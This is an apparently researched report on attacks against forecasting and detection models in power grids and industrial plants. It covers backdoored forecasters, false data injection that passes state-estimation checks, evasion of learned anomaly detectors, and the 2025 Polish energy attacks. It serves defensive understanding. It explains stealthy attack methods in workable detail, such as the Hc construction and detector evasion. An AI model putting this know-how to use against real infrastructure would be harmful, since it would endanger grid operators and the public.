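Every process kept more than 90% of its savings under the hidden attack. Under the conspicuous attack, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate. More flexible plants had larger savings to lose, but hidden attacks reduced savings by a similar share at every plant.

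The strongest attack removed nearly all the benefit of flexible production in winter, but much of the benefit remained in summer, when solar power strongly influences the daily price pattern and the attacker struggled to reverse that pattern.

This result is somewhat reassuring for factory owners, especially since the attacker knew more than a real one probably would. But the mirror is a crude target. An attacker who knew a factory's storage and production limits could aim for the hours when a small price change would do the most damage, and Kortmann and Cramer expect such attacks to cost the factory more. They also studied one factory at a time. If many factories used the same falsified forecast, they might all increase their consumption during the same expensive hours, which could strain the grid and raise their costs.

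### The same error at a different moment

Direction also matters for demand forecasts, and timing can matter just as much. Timing helps explain the failures in the simulated blackout recovery that Chao and colleagues studied.

In the worst-hit section of the grid, demand in the first stage of recovery was 669 kW instead of the planned 648 kW, and the generators absorbed this error of about 3%. The plan failed in the second stage, when the error was almost the same in kilowatts but less than 1% of demand. From that stage onwards, the simulation limited how quickly the generators that set the section's voltage and frequency could change their output.

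The attack did not change the order in which the plan reconnected customers, so an operator would not have found the problem by comparing the plan with one based on clean forecasts. The problem would have appeared only when the generators had to meet actual demand.

Falsifying more values did not reliably make the consequences worse. One section failed when an attack altered eight carefully chosen values, but kept working when another attack altered 72 weather values. The number of altered inputs is therefore as poor a guide to the consequences as the average forecast error.

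### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far stop working soon after the false inputs stop, but poisoning can last much longer. If a forecaster trains on the past 12 months of field data, a false reading can influence its forecasts for up to a year, even if the owner repairs the compromised device the next day.

The length of a compromise also determines what share of the training data is false. One bad day is less than 0.3% of a year's data, but three bad months are a quarter. Suppose a simple forecaster predicts demand at 6 pm next Monday from the past 12 Mondays, when demand was always 100 MW. An attacker makes the recorded total 5% too low for some of those weeks. The forecaster might use the mean of the 12 readings or their median, which ignores a few unusual values:

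| Falsified weeks out of 12 | Error if the forecaster uses the mean | Error if it uses the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% too low | None |
| 3 | 1.3% too low | None |
| 7 | 2.9% too low | 5% too low |
| 12 | 5% too low | 5% too low |

The median is better until most of the readings are false, and then it is worse. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, describe a similar pattern in more sophisticated methods. Most perform well when few training values are false, but many fail when the share is high. Song and Wang consider a high share more likely in a deliberate attack than in an accident.

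Some methods fit a model, discard the readings that fit worst, and repeat. If false data pulls the first fit far enough from the truth, the genuine readings will seem to fit worst. The method then discards them and keeps the false data, an effect statisticians call swamping.

Song and Wang's method relies on false values standing out from ordinary measurement error. That is realistic for an attacker in a hurry, but someone who controls a device for months could shift its readings by a fraction of a percent each week, which would be much harder to distinguish from a gradual change in demand.

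An accuracy test may not reveal the problem either. Engineers usually test a new forecaster on recent data that they kept out of training. If the same compromised devices supplied that data, the forecaster can match it closely and still be wrong about actual demand. For example, if a group of meters reported 5% too little in both the training and test data, a model that forecasts 5% too little will appear accurate. Comparing the forecasts with an independent measurement, such as the power flowing through a substation, could expose the difference.

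### Hidden triggers

The most controllable kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its inputs. A backdoored solar forecaster might be accurate every day for a year, then predict far too much evening power when a certain small ripple appears in the morning's readings. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the ripple.

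To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some stretches of training data and replaces the readings that follow with the false forecast they want. These later readings serve as the forecaster's training labels and often come from the same device, so someone who controls that device for long enough can supply both the trigger and the labels. They can also insert the trigger later, when they want to use the backdoor. In an image dataset, the attacker would often need to change both the pictures and the labels that people have given them.

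*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes BackTime (2024) as the first attempt to plant backdoors in forecasting models. BackTime trains the forecaster alongside a second network that produces triggers suited to the data, and the forecaster learns to respond to them. A later method, BadTime, extended the idea to longer forecasts. Both use simple, preset shapes for the false forecast and place them at the start of the forecast period, whether or not an error at that time would hurt the grid.

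GridTroj, an attack designed by Chen, Xie and colleagues, first tests which part of the forecast period most affects the cost of operating a local grid. It then searches past data for stretches that would be especially costly if the forecaster predicted them for that part of the period, and slightly alters the costliest ones to raise the cost further. Because the false forecast closely resembles something that once happened, it is harder to dismiss as impossible.

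GridTroj also selects which data series to falsify and which training examples to poison. Some of these examples already resemble the false forecast, so a smaller trigger is enough. Others are as different from it as possible, so the model learns to associate the false forecast with the trigger rather than the surrounding data. The trigger can consist of several small pieces spread over the model's input period and placed where the model's attention is highest.

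In tests by Chen, Xie and colleagues, GridTroj disrupted three tasks in local grid operation more than earlier attacks did. In their motivating example, it produced a smaller deviation than BackTime but a larger operating loss. This agrees with Kortmann and Cramer's result for prices, although the two teams studied different models and attacks.

These attacks would be hard to carry out in practice. Chen, Xie and colleagues call their attacker black-box because the attacker doesn't know the forecaster's design or parameters. But they assume the attacker can change the training data and see the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the program that uses the forecasts. The attacker must then get the trigger into the live data after the operator has retrained the model. An earlier poisoning attack aimed at operating costs needed even more access, because it falsified a random half of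 the training examples, and it worked only on a linear model.

A supplier of pretrained models could avoid some of these obstacles. Some utilities now build forecasters by taking a large model that another organisation has trained on many kinds of data and adapting it to their own. Researchers have planted triangular-wave triggers in pretrained models that classify time series. Chen, Xie and colleagues did not test forecasters built on large language models, partly because they doubted that planting such controllable behaviour in them was practical.

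Sharing a pretrained model could also make evasion attacks easier. If the model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate for every forecaster built from it. Attacks designed on the surrogate might transfer poorly to some utilities, because adapting the model to local data would change its responses somewhat, but the attacker would not have to build a surrogate from scratch.

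## Can attack detectors be fooled too, and do physical laws prevent it?

Operators can check measurements of the grid's present state against physical laws, which they can't do with a forecast of tomorrow's demand. The power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out, and the voltages at the two ends of a line determine the flow between them. A false reading that breaks these rules will be inconsistent with nearby readings. Operators therefore run a physical check on their measurements, and researchers have proposed learned detectors to find false data that passes it, so an attacker may have to get past both.

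### State estimation and the residual

A transmission grid usually has more measurements than the operator strictly needs. State estimation uses the surplus to reduce the effect of meter errors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, describe the simpler, linear version:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m measurements, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each bus. e is the list of the meters' random errors. H is a table that engineers derive from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Each entry is the amount one measurement changes when one unknown quantity rises by one unit.

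The operator calculates the state that fits the readings best, usually by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

R contains the variances of the meters' errors, so more accurate meters have more influence on the estimate, x̂. The part of the readings that the estimate can't explain is the residual:

r = z − Hx̂

Bad-data detection raises an alarm if the residual is too large. According to *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the most widely used test squares each residual, divides it by that meter's error variance and sums the results. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate. *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021)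 describes an alternative test that scales each residual by its expected size and checks the largest. This test has the advantage of pointing to a suspect meter.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same power flow, each with a typical error of 1 MW. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings:

| Readings (MW) | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squared residuals |
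|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| First meter raised by 9: 109, 101, 99 | 103 | 6, −2, −4 | 56 |
| All three raised by 9: 109, 110, 108 | 109 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |

With three meters and one unknown, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of about 9.2. Raising one reading by 9 MW pushes the test statistic far above that threshold, but raising all three by 9 MW doesn't change the residuals, even though the estimate is now badly wrong.

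### Why consistent false data passes

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same thing can happen in any grid that uses the linear model. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to cause in the estimated state. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

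(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. In the three-meter example, c is 9 and a is (9, 9, 9). The algebra works for a c of any size, so a stricter threshold wouldn't help. It would only produce more false alarms on genuine data.

The attack works because the check tests whether the readings agree with one another, and false readings can agree. But making them agree takes a lot of work. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) considers an attacker who wants to hide excessive power consumption. Lowering only the consumption reading would leave some of the reported generation unaccounted for, so the attacker also has to falsify the readings for generation and the flows in between.

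Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters, whichever meters they are, can construct some hidden attack. In the example, m − n is 2, so the attacker needs all three meters. In larger grids, a well-chosen set can be much smaller, because each state variable affects only the readings near it.

The standard 14-bus test grid has 20 lines. With one flow meter on each line and a meter for the net power entering the grid at each bus, there are 34 measurements for 13 unknown angles. By the general rule, an attacker who controls any 22 meters can carry out a hidden attack. But bus 1 connects only to buses 2 and 5, so an attacker can shift its estimated angle and stay hidden with just five meters, the two on its lines and the three that measure net power at buses 1, 2 and 5.

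The attacker also needs to know H. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (2021) tested an attacker who has to work out the grid's layout, using this same shift at bus 1. About 80% of the attempts stayed below the alarm limit. When the attacker then calculated their own version of the operator's residual and held back whenever it was too high, the attacks avoided detection. Lacking a network diagram is therefore a weak obstacle for an intruder who can read enough measurements. The attacker's knowledge goes out of date when the grid's configuration changes, and some researchers propose changing it deliberately, an approach called moving target defence.

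The attacker also has to prepare a consistent set of changes within one sampling period, which Li and colleagues put at about two to four seconds for a traditional SCADA system. Modern computers can easily do the calculation for a small test grid, but getting the changes to every compromised meter in time may be harder.

### The full equations help against large changes

The linear model is an approximation that assumes line resistance is negligible, neighbouring buses have similar voltage angles, and all voltages are at their nominal level (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*). The full alternating-current (AC) model drops these assumptions and replaces Hx with a set of nonlinear functions, h(x). To leave the residual unchanged, the attacker has to add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, and this amount depends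 on the state of the grid at that moment. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) identifies working out the readings for the false state as the main obstacle to such an attack.

A single line shows how much difference this makes. Suppose its flow is 1,000 × sin θ MW, where θ is the difference in voltage angle between its ends, and θ is now 10°. An attacker who uses the linear approximation makes these mistakes:

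| False increase in angle | Change in flow, linear model | Change in flow, full equation | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 17.5 MW | 17.2 MW | 0.3 MW |
| 10° | 174.5 MW | 168.4 MW | 6.2 MW |

If the meter's typical error is 1 MW, the first mismatch is too small to distinguish from noise, while the second is easy to detect. The full equations therefore protect well against large changes made with a crude model of the grid, but less well against small changes or an attacker with enough data to estimate the current state and calculate the flows properly.

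False data can also be too consistent. Some attacks use a neural network to generate a complete set of false readings instead of adding Hc to genuine ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures* examined three such attacks, all of which train their networks to minimise squared error. A network trained this way learns to predict average values, so its output tends to lack the random error of real meters. In the three-meter example, readings of 109, 109 and 109 would have residuals of exactly zero. The standard test raises no alarm because it checks only for large residuals, but three real meters would almost never agree this closely for hours.

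This signature seems useful against the three attacks in the study, but the study did not cover attackers who know about such a detector. Those attackers could add artificial noise. The original attack doesn't need to, because it keeps the noise in the genuine readings.

### Adding a learned detector

False data of the form Hc describes a possible state of the grid, but perhaps not a likely one. If the flow on a line is usually about 60 MW at three on a Sunday morning, three consistent readings of 109 MW are suspicious. Detectors trained on past data can recognise such unusual readings, and they need no new meters because they run as software in the control centre. But they are usually neural networks, so adversarial examples might fool them too.

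The August 2026 task force report by Zografopoulos and colleagues compares gradient-sign attacks on an image classifier and on a grid detector. The comparison comes from a 2025 paper by Chen, Xu and colleagues. Larger changes to an image quickly make the attack more successful, while the image looks almost the same. With grid measurements, the success rate stays low as the changes grow, and the residual rises steadily, crossing the alarm threshold before the attack fools the learned detector often enough to be useful.

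The learned detector's gradient contains no information about which readings have to move together, as the three meters show. Suppose the attacker has raised all the readings by 9 MW, and the detector flags the result. The attacker then follows the gradient, raising the first and third readings by 3 MW and lowering the second by 3 MW. The readings become 112, 107 and 111, and the estimate is 110. The residuals are 2, −3 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, which is above the threshold of 9.2.

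An attacker can add that information. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which the extra change, v, must have the form Hc, so that the total still passes the physical check. At each step, the attacker keeps the gradient's values for as many of the compromised meters as can vary independently, and calculates the others from them. *LESSON* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that instead changes the state variables directly and then calculates the matching readings, so every change it tries is consistent.

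Physical laws still limit the attacker. In the three-meter example, only one reading can vary independently, so all three have to change by the same amount. If the learned detector flags an estimate of 109 MW but accepts 107 MW, the attacker can avoid detection only by reducing the false rise from 9 MW to 7 MW. A larger grid has more state variables, so an attacker could keep most of the error at one bus and adjust the values at others to make the overall pattern look more normal.

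Change of attack intensity (CAI) measures how much of the original attack remains after it has been disguised. A value close to one means the attack is largely intact. If CAI is calculated as a simple ratio of sizes, the attack in the example would score 7/9, or about 0.78. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, studies generally find that attacks with a higher success rate have a lower CAI. A success rate alone can therefore exaggerate the danger, because an attack that fools the detector every time may no longer do what the attacker wanted.

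Attacks on detectors can have very high success rates. Tian and colleagues attacked networks that detect false data and locate it in the grid. They tested four versions of the attack, with different requirements for the resulting estimation error and for which locations the detector should report. On a 118-bus grid, all four succeeded every time. On 14-bus and 30-bus grids, the hardest version still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and most of the others came close to 100%.

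The larger grid may have been easier to attack because it has more state variables to adjust, although the study did not isolate this cause. The success rate fell as the original false data injection grew, because a larger injection needed a larger disguise, which was harder to find within the physical limits. All these results are for the linear model. Tian and colleagues expect AC estimation to have similar flaws but left that for later work. They also assume the attacker can already carry out an ordinary hidden injection, which is the hard part in practice.

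### Water and industrial plants

A water-treatment plant obeys physical laws too, but operators rarely have a complete set of equations connecting its pumps, valves, filters and chemical doses. Learned detectors instead use data to model what normal readings look like. Some predict the next readings from recent ones. Others are autoencoders, networks that compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct it. Both types raise an alarm when their output differs too much from the actual readings. This difference is much like the residual in state estimation, except that a trained model replaces H.

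Many experiments use data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down but working six-stage plant in Singapore. Its public dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks, such as attempts to overflow a tank or burst a pipe.

Zizzo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, trained a neural network to detect the attacks in this data, then tried to hide them from it. They succeeded by falsifying an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors, according to a summary by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*.

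Erba, Tippenhauer and colleagues (2019) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. They tested replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while doing damage. Researchers commonly regard replay as a very strong attack, but when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the plant's signals, it performed badly and increased the number of alarms.

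Replaying old readings can fail because genuine signals are related. If an attacker drains a tank while replaying yesterday's steady water level, the untouched flow meter on the outlet will still show water leaving. A detector that has learned how level and flow are related will flag the mismatch. Erba and colleagues therefore also designed attacks that learn these relationships and adjust the false readings to fit the ones the attacker can't change. These attacks worked without access to the detector, transferred between three types of neural network, and ran in real time on an industrial testbed.

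The two results are compatible. An attacker who replays old data must control almost every signal, while one who tailors the changes to the detector needs far fewer. The number of sensors an attacker needs therefore depends on the attack as well as the plant, and testing a detector only against replay attacks would make it look much safer than it is.

### When the plant also has fixed rules

Plant engineers often write simple rules by hand. One rule at SWaT requires that if the water in a tank falls to 500 mm or below, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such rules stop adversarial examples. The attacker knew the learned detector completely but could find out only whether data passed the rules.

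A plain gradient attack cut the detector's accuracy from 89% to 29% by changing sensor readings by 10% and altering the reported states of valves and pumps. But the plant's 23 rules caught 88% of the altered data. The researchers then added a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, to find valve and pump states that passed the rules. The adapted attack evaded the rules and still cut accuracy to 40%.

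Accuracy hides an important difference, however. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacked moments that the detector flags:

| Data the detector reads | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial changes | 89% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sensors changed by 1%, valves and pumps unchanged | 52% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Sensors changed by 10%, valves and pumps also changed | 29% | 0.12 | 0.84 |
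| The same, adapted to pass the rules | 40% | 0.14 | 0.76 |

The attack that passed the rules mainly caused false alarms. It is a poor way to stay hidden, because the detector still flagged about three-quarters of the attacked moments. But only one alarm in seven was correct, which could do real harm because operators may stop believing a detector that is usually wrong.

The change of only 1% to the sensors hid attacks better, and the detector missed nearly half of the attacked moments instead of 14%. Jia and colleagues tested the rules only on attacks that also changed valves and pumps. They observed that the rules depend mainly on valve and pump states, so a small change to a sensor hardly affects them. The 88% figure therefore probably overstates how well the rules would protect against small changes to sensors alone. More than 70% of the detected attacks broke the same rule, and seven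 of the rules detected no attacks.

The experiment used recorded data, and the researchers did not test whether their attacks could damage the plant. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, went further in this respect. They built a liquid-mixing system from commercial industrial equipment and trained programs to disturb it slightly at chosen moments, reducing product quality and wearing out its moving parts while avoiding detection. They tested this against five types of neural network. The reduction in recall depended strongly on how much the attacker knew about the detector:

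| Attacker's knowledge | Reduction in recall |
|---|---|
| Black-box | 17–28% |
| Grey-box | 29–69% |
| White-box | Up to 99.95% |

The black-box figures are probably the best guide to what an outsider could do at first, and in those tests the detectors remain mostly effective. An intruder who stays in the network for months might learn enough to carry out the attacks lower in the table. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that use fixed physical rules. They expect small delays to be easiest to hide in processes such as blending and filtering, where stored liquid and natural variation mask them, and harder in machinery that depends on precise timing.

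### Changing only when messages arrive

Ennaji and colleagues attacked a detector that looks for malicious network traffic instead of false sensor readings. The detector divides time into two-second windows and calculates five figures for each connection in each window, including the number of messages and the average gap between them. A learned model then classifies the window as harmless or malicious.

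The attacker changes only the timing of the messages. Suppose a malicious program sends six messages between 1.7 and 1.95 seconds, all in the first window. If it delays three of them by 0.3 seconds, the detector counts three messages in each of two windows, and neither count may look unusual. The attacker doesn't need to query the detector or know its design, although a rough idea of the window length helps.

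The researchers tested this on two public datasets with three kinds of model. The table shows the share of previously detected windows that the attack hid when it could move messages by up to one second:

| Dataset and malicious traffic | Share hidden, across the three models |
|---|---|
| DataSense: distributed denial of service | 85–96% |
| DataSense: malware | 10–28% |
| ToN-IoT: backdoor | 17–23% |
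| ToN-IoT: ransomware | 6–41% |
| ToN-IoT: denial of service, scanning, password attacks | 0–1.4% |

The attack works only if a connection lasts for several windows and has messages close enough to a window boundary to move across it. The highest success figures are for denial-of-service traffic, which consists of slow, sparse connections. Moving their few messages can leave a window empty, with no record for the model to classify. Part of the success therefore comes from removing windows rather than fooling the model.

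Large timing changes are easier to detect. In tests on the backdoor traffic, 92% of the altered traffic passed a detector that looks for clock drift when timing changes were limited to a tenth of a second, but only 34% passed when the limit was a full second. An operator who runs such a detector would force the attacker to make smaller timing changes, which have less effect.

A physical check wouldn't detect these delays because no reading changes, but it might detect the hidden traffic's later effects on the plant. Timing errors can also falsify a measurement directly, because phasor measurement units depend on satellite timestamps. A 50 Hz wave completes a 360° cycle in 20 milliseconds, so a timestamp wrong by one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18°. Ennaji and colleagues cite earlier research in which false satellite signals corrupted these timestamps and degraded fault detection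 and voltage-stability monitoring. State estimation could detect an error this large if other meters covered the same part of the grid.

### How much protection comes from spare measurements

The physical check can even protect a forecaster, provided that the attacker doesn't control all the meters it compares. Suppose the three meters from the earlier example measure the demand that the 24-reading forecaster uses. To raise one forecast by the full 6 MW, the attacker has to shift each of the 24 hourly estimates by 1 MW in the right direction. The table assumes that the meters' random errors are independent and that the operator's false-alarm rate is 1%:

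| Meters the attacker controls | Change to each | Chance of an alarm each hour | Chance of no alarm in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | None | 1% | 79% |
| One | 3 MW | 34% | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Two | 1.5 MW | 6% | 22% |
| All three | 1 MW | 1% | 79% |

An attacker who controls one meter is almost certain to cause an alarm during the day. If the attacker controls all three, alarms are no more frequent than usual, so the check offers no protection. Breaking into a shared gateway could give an attacker control of all three.

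Learned detectors also benefit from spare measurements. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested poisoning attacks on an autoencoder that is repeatedly retrained on new data from SWaT. The attacker tries to shift what the detector treats as normal so that it misses a later attack. This worked for only four of ten attacks, and those had to be much milder than the originals. For three attacks, adding just two related sensors to the model prevented the poisoning, because the detector checks whether its inputs agree.

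Protection is therefore likely to be strongest in transmission grids, where measurements are plentiful. Local distribution grids, which connect most rooftop solar panels and home batteries, have far fewer. Sayghe and colleagues report that measurements in these grids often arrive 15 minutes or more apart, and may be inaccurate or taken at slightly different times.

Under the m − n rule, an attacker must control at least 61 meters to be guaranteed a hidden attack on a transmission grid with 90 measurements for 30 unknowns. On a distribution grid with 32 measurements for 30 unknowns, three meters are enough for that guarantee.

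Some of those 32 may not be real measurements, because operators of distribution grids commonly fill gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are estimates from load forecasts or historical data. If an attacker has already distorted the forecast, the false figure enters the estimate of the grid's state as if it were a measurement. Giving pseudo-measurements little weight limits the damage, but then they can do little to expose a false reading from a real meter.

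## Have real attackers done this, and would they need to?

As of December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have used adversarial examples against a power grid's models. To show that the threat to energy systems is real, Zografopoulos and colleagues list past incidents, including blackouts, ransomware and flaws in solar inverters, but none involves an adversarial example. Someone may still have tried, since companies don't disclose every incident and this kind of attack would be easy to mistake for an ordinary bad forecast.

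The known attacks on grids used simpler methods than adversarial examples. On 23 December 2015, intruders who had started with phishing emails took over control screens at Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers. Up to 225,000 customers lost power for about three hours, in the first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack, according to *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026). A year later, malware called Industroyer cut power in Kyiv for an hour. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) describes it as able to operate at the control level without a person directing it. Neither attack had to mislead a forecast or a detector, because the attackers could command the equipment directly.

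### Poland, 29 December 2025

The best-documented recent case is a series of attacks in Poland during frost and snowstorms just before New Year. They targeted more than 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant. CERT Polska, one of the country's three national computer security incident teams, investigated the attacks. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

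At the wind and solar sites, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the distribution grid. Every substation had a firewall with a remote login that was open to the internet and required no second proof of identity. The firewall sat in front of a remote terminal unit, the controller that sends the site's measurements to the grid operator and receives the operator's commands. The attackers damaged these controllers, usually by logging in with a default password and installing corrupted software. The sites kept generating electricity, but the operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

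CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. Even if all 30 sites had stopped at once, the Polish grid would have remained stable at the time.

The attack on the large heat and power plant took longer to prepare. Between March and July 2025, intruders in its network copied a database of passwords and looked for computers with "scada" in their names. More intrusions followed late in the year, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind the earlier and later activity. On 29 December the attackers launched DynoWiper, a program that overwrites and deletes files. Security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. A slightly modified version also failed later that day, and the plant's customers did not lose heating.

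At each wind and solar site, the attackers reached the device that reports measurements to the grid operator and chose to wreck it. This matters for adversarial examples because someone with the same access might have falsified the readings instead. However, making a controller send plausible false values is much harder than making it crash, and there is no evidence that these attackers could have done it.

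Polish grid operators typically require these controllers to communicate over a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from a site into the operator's network. The serial link would probably not stop a false reading, because the reading travels as an ordinary message.

### The half million who did not lose power

The Polish attacks did not interrupt anyone's electricity or the heat supply from the large plant. Some papers still describe them as a blackout, and Zografopoulos and colleagues associate them with a grid outage that affected about half a million people. Nearly half a million is the number of customers who get their heat from that plant.

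The mistaken belief that hackers have already caused a mass blackout through small renewable sites may have started with people misreading warnings about what could have happened. In January 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told reporters that 500,000 people would have lost electricity if the attacks had succeeded (Insurance Journal, *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties*, 2026). Ormiston (2026), in *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'*, gives the same number for consumers who could have lost their heating.

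*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026) cites an estimate that a broader compromise in Poland could have removed more than 1,000 MW of generation. In *Resilience Revisited*, Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos (2026) simulated a loss of that size on a 39-bus test grid. When one 190 MW solar plant stopped, the grid hardly reacted. When six plants producing 1,115 MW in total stopped together while demand was 25% above normal, the remaining generators fell out of step with one another and the grid collapsed within seconds.

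The simulation doesn't contradict CERT Polska's finding. The six plants made up about a tenth of the test grid's capacity, but Poland belongs to the much larger continental European grid, which has 3,000 MW of fast reserve, nearly three times what the simulated attack removed.

### Who did it

CERT Polska and the Slovak security company ESET reached different conclusions about who the attackers were. CERT Polska studied the hijacked servers and routers the attackers used and found a large overlap with those used by a group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, which analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). ESET studied the malware and linked it to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, according to European Pravda's *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб’єкти* (2026). CERT Polska also noticed a resemblance to Sandworm's tools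 but considered it too weak to identify anyone. ESET acknowledged that other groups might have carried out other parts of the operation.

In July 2026 the UK and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack on Poland's power grid, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). In a statement that month, *Cyber / Russia*, the EU accused the centre of sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. This settles the official position, but not necessarily the technical argument. The attribution took more than six months, even though the attackers had left behind wrecked equipment and samples of their malware.

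If the attribution is right, the group had already worked quietly in the Dragonfly campaign, which collected details of energy companies' control systems from 2011 to 2014 without trying to disrupt them. CERT Polska knows of no earlier destructive attack publicly attributed to the group.

### The plant that suspected its contractor

In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed another attack from the same morning. At about 7 am, the steam turbine and water treatment system had stopped at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. Staff restarted the equipment quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day, so it treated the shutdown as a possible cyberattack.

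After an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the attackers back to one of the wind farms. They went from its firewall to a cellular router, whose SIM card connected it to a private data network run by the distribution grid operator. Any device on that network could contact any other. The attackers searched the network, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used that controller to enter the plant's control network.

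The attackers explored the plant's network for a week. On 29 December, they switched its controllers off and locked them with a new password. They were still in the network when staff began repairs at about 7:30 am, and they stayed for more than two and a half hours.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used a private cellular network in this way. Companies it surveyed commonly had the same open configuration, and it believes many networks abroad do too. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the wind farm and the heat plant had no direct relationship apart from sharing the network, so an inventory of the plant's own suppliers and data feeds could easily have missed the wind farm as an entry point.

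Investigators nearly lost the evidence of the attack. Staff reset the plant's controllers to get them working again, which erased their logs. The attackers damaged the controller they had come through so badly that a forensic laboratory recovered nothing from it, and they also reset the wind farm's router and firewall. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because the router happened to run older software that kept its event log through a reset.

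### Would anyone recognise an adversarial example?

At the smaller plant, the operators didn't suspect an attack even when a turbine stopped. A demand forecast that is 1% too low would give operators far less reason to suspect one, because forecasts are wrong every day.

Some arithmetic shows how long a small, steady push could stay hidden. Suppose a forecaster's average error for the day varies by about 2% of demand in either direction (one standard deviation), has no bias over the long run, and is independent from one day to the next. Over n days, the mean of these errors then has a standard deviation of 2%/√n. If an attacker shifts every forecast by the same amount, b, and the operator becomes suspicious once the mean error reaches three standard deviations, that takes about (3 × 2%/b)² days:

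| Shift in every forecast | Days until it stands out |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9 |
| 1% | 36 |
| 0.5% | 144 |
| 0.25% | 576 |

Real forecast errors tend to persist for several days, so the bias would take longer to notice. Once engineers noticed it, they would consider innocent causes first, such as new rooftop panels or a faulty sensor. They might retrain the model to correct the bias and never find out why it appeared.

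An adversarial attack might leave no damaged equipment to examine. To identify one, an investigator would need the exact inputs the model received and an independent record of what they should have been, such as the weather supplier's own archive. Running the model on both would show whether tiny differences had caused large errors, and whether those errors repeatedly benefited someone. An operator who stores only the finished forecasts can't make this comparison.

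Such a case could also go unreported under existing rules. CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures, not only confirmed incidents, which The Record notes is more than the EU's NIS2 security law requires.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that small, quiet attacks haven't happened. It is stronger evidence that nobody has caused a major outage this way, because a major outage would have led to an investigation.

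### Switching hijacked appliances together

An attacker who controls many devices may not need to mislead a model. In a load-altering attack, they switch thousands of hijacked appliances on or off at once. Electric car chargers, heat pumps and air conditioners suit this best because each uses a lot of power. The grid's frequency falls if demand suddenly exceeds supply and rises if supply exceeds demand.

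*Who Controls Your Power Grid?* (Goerke, Märtz and Baumgart) describes how the European grid, which runs at 50 Hz, responds to a sudden imbalance between supply and demand. The first reserve starts automatically and must reach its full 3,000 MW within 30 seconds. A second reserve can take 30 seconds to react and five minutes to reach full power, which is too slow to stop a sudden change. If the frequency falls to 49 Hz, European rules call for load shedding, which means cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. According to a model the paper cites, an attacker would need to control 4,500 MW to push the frequency that low, though the amount depends on total demand at the time.

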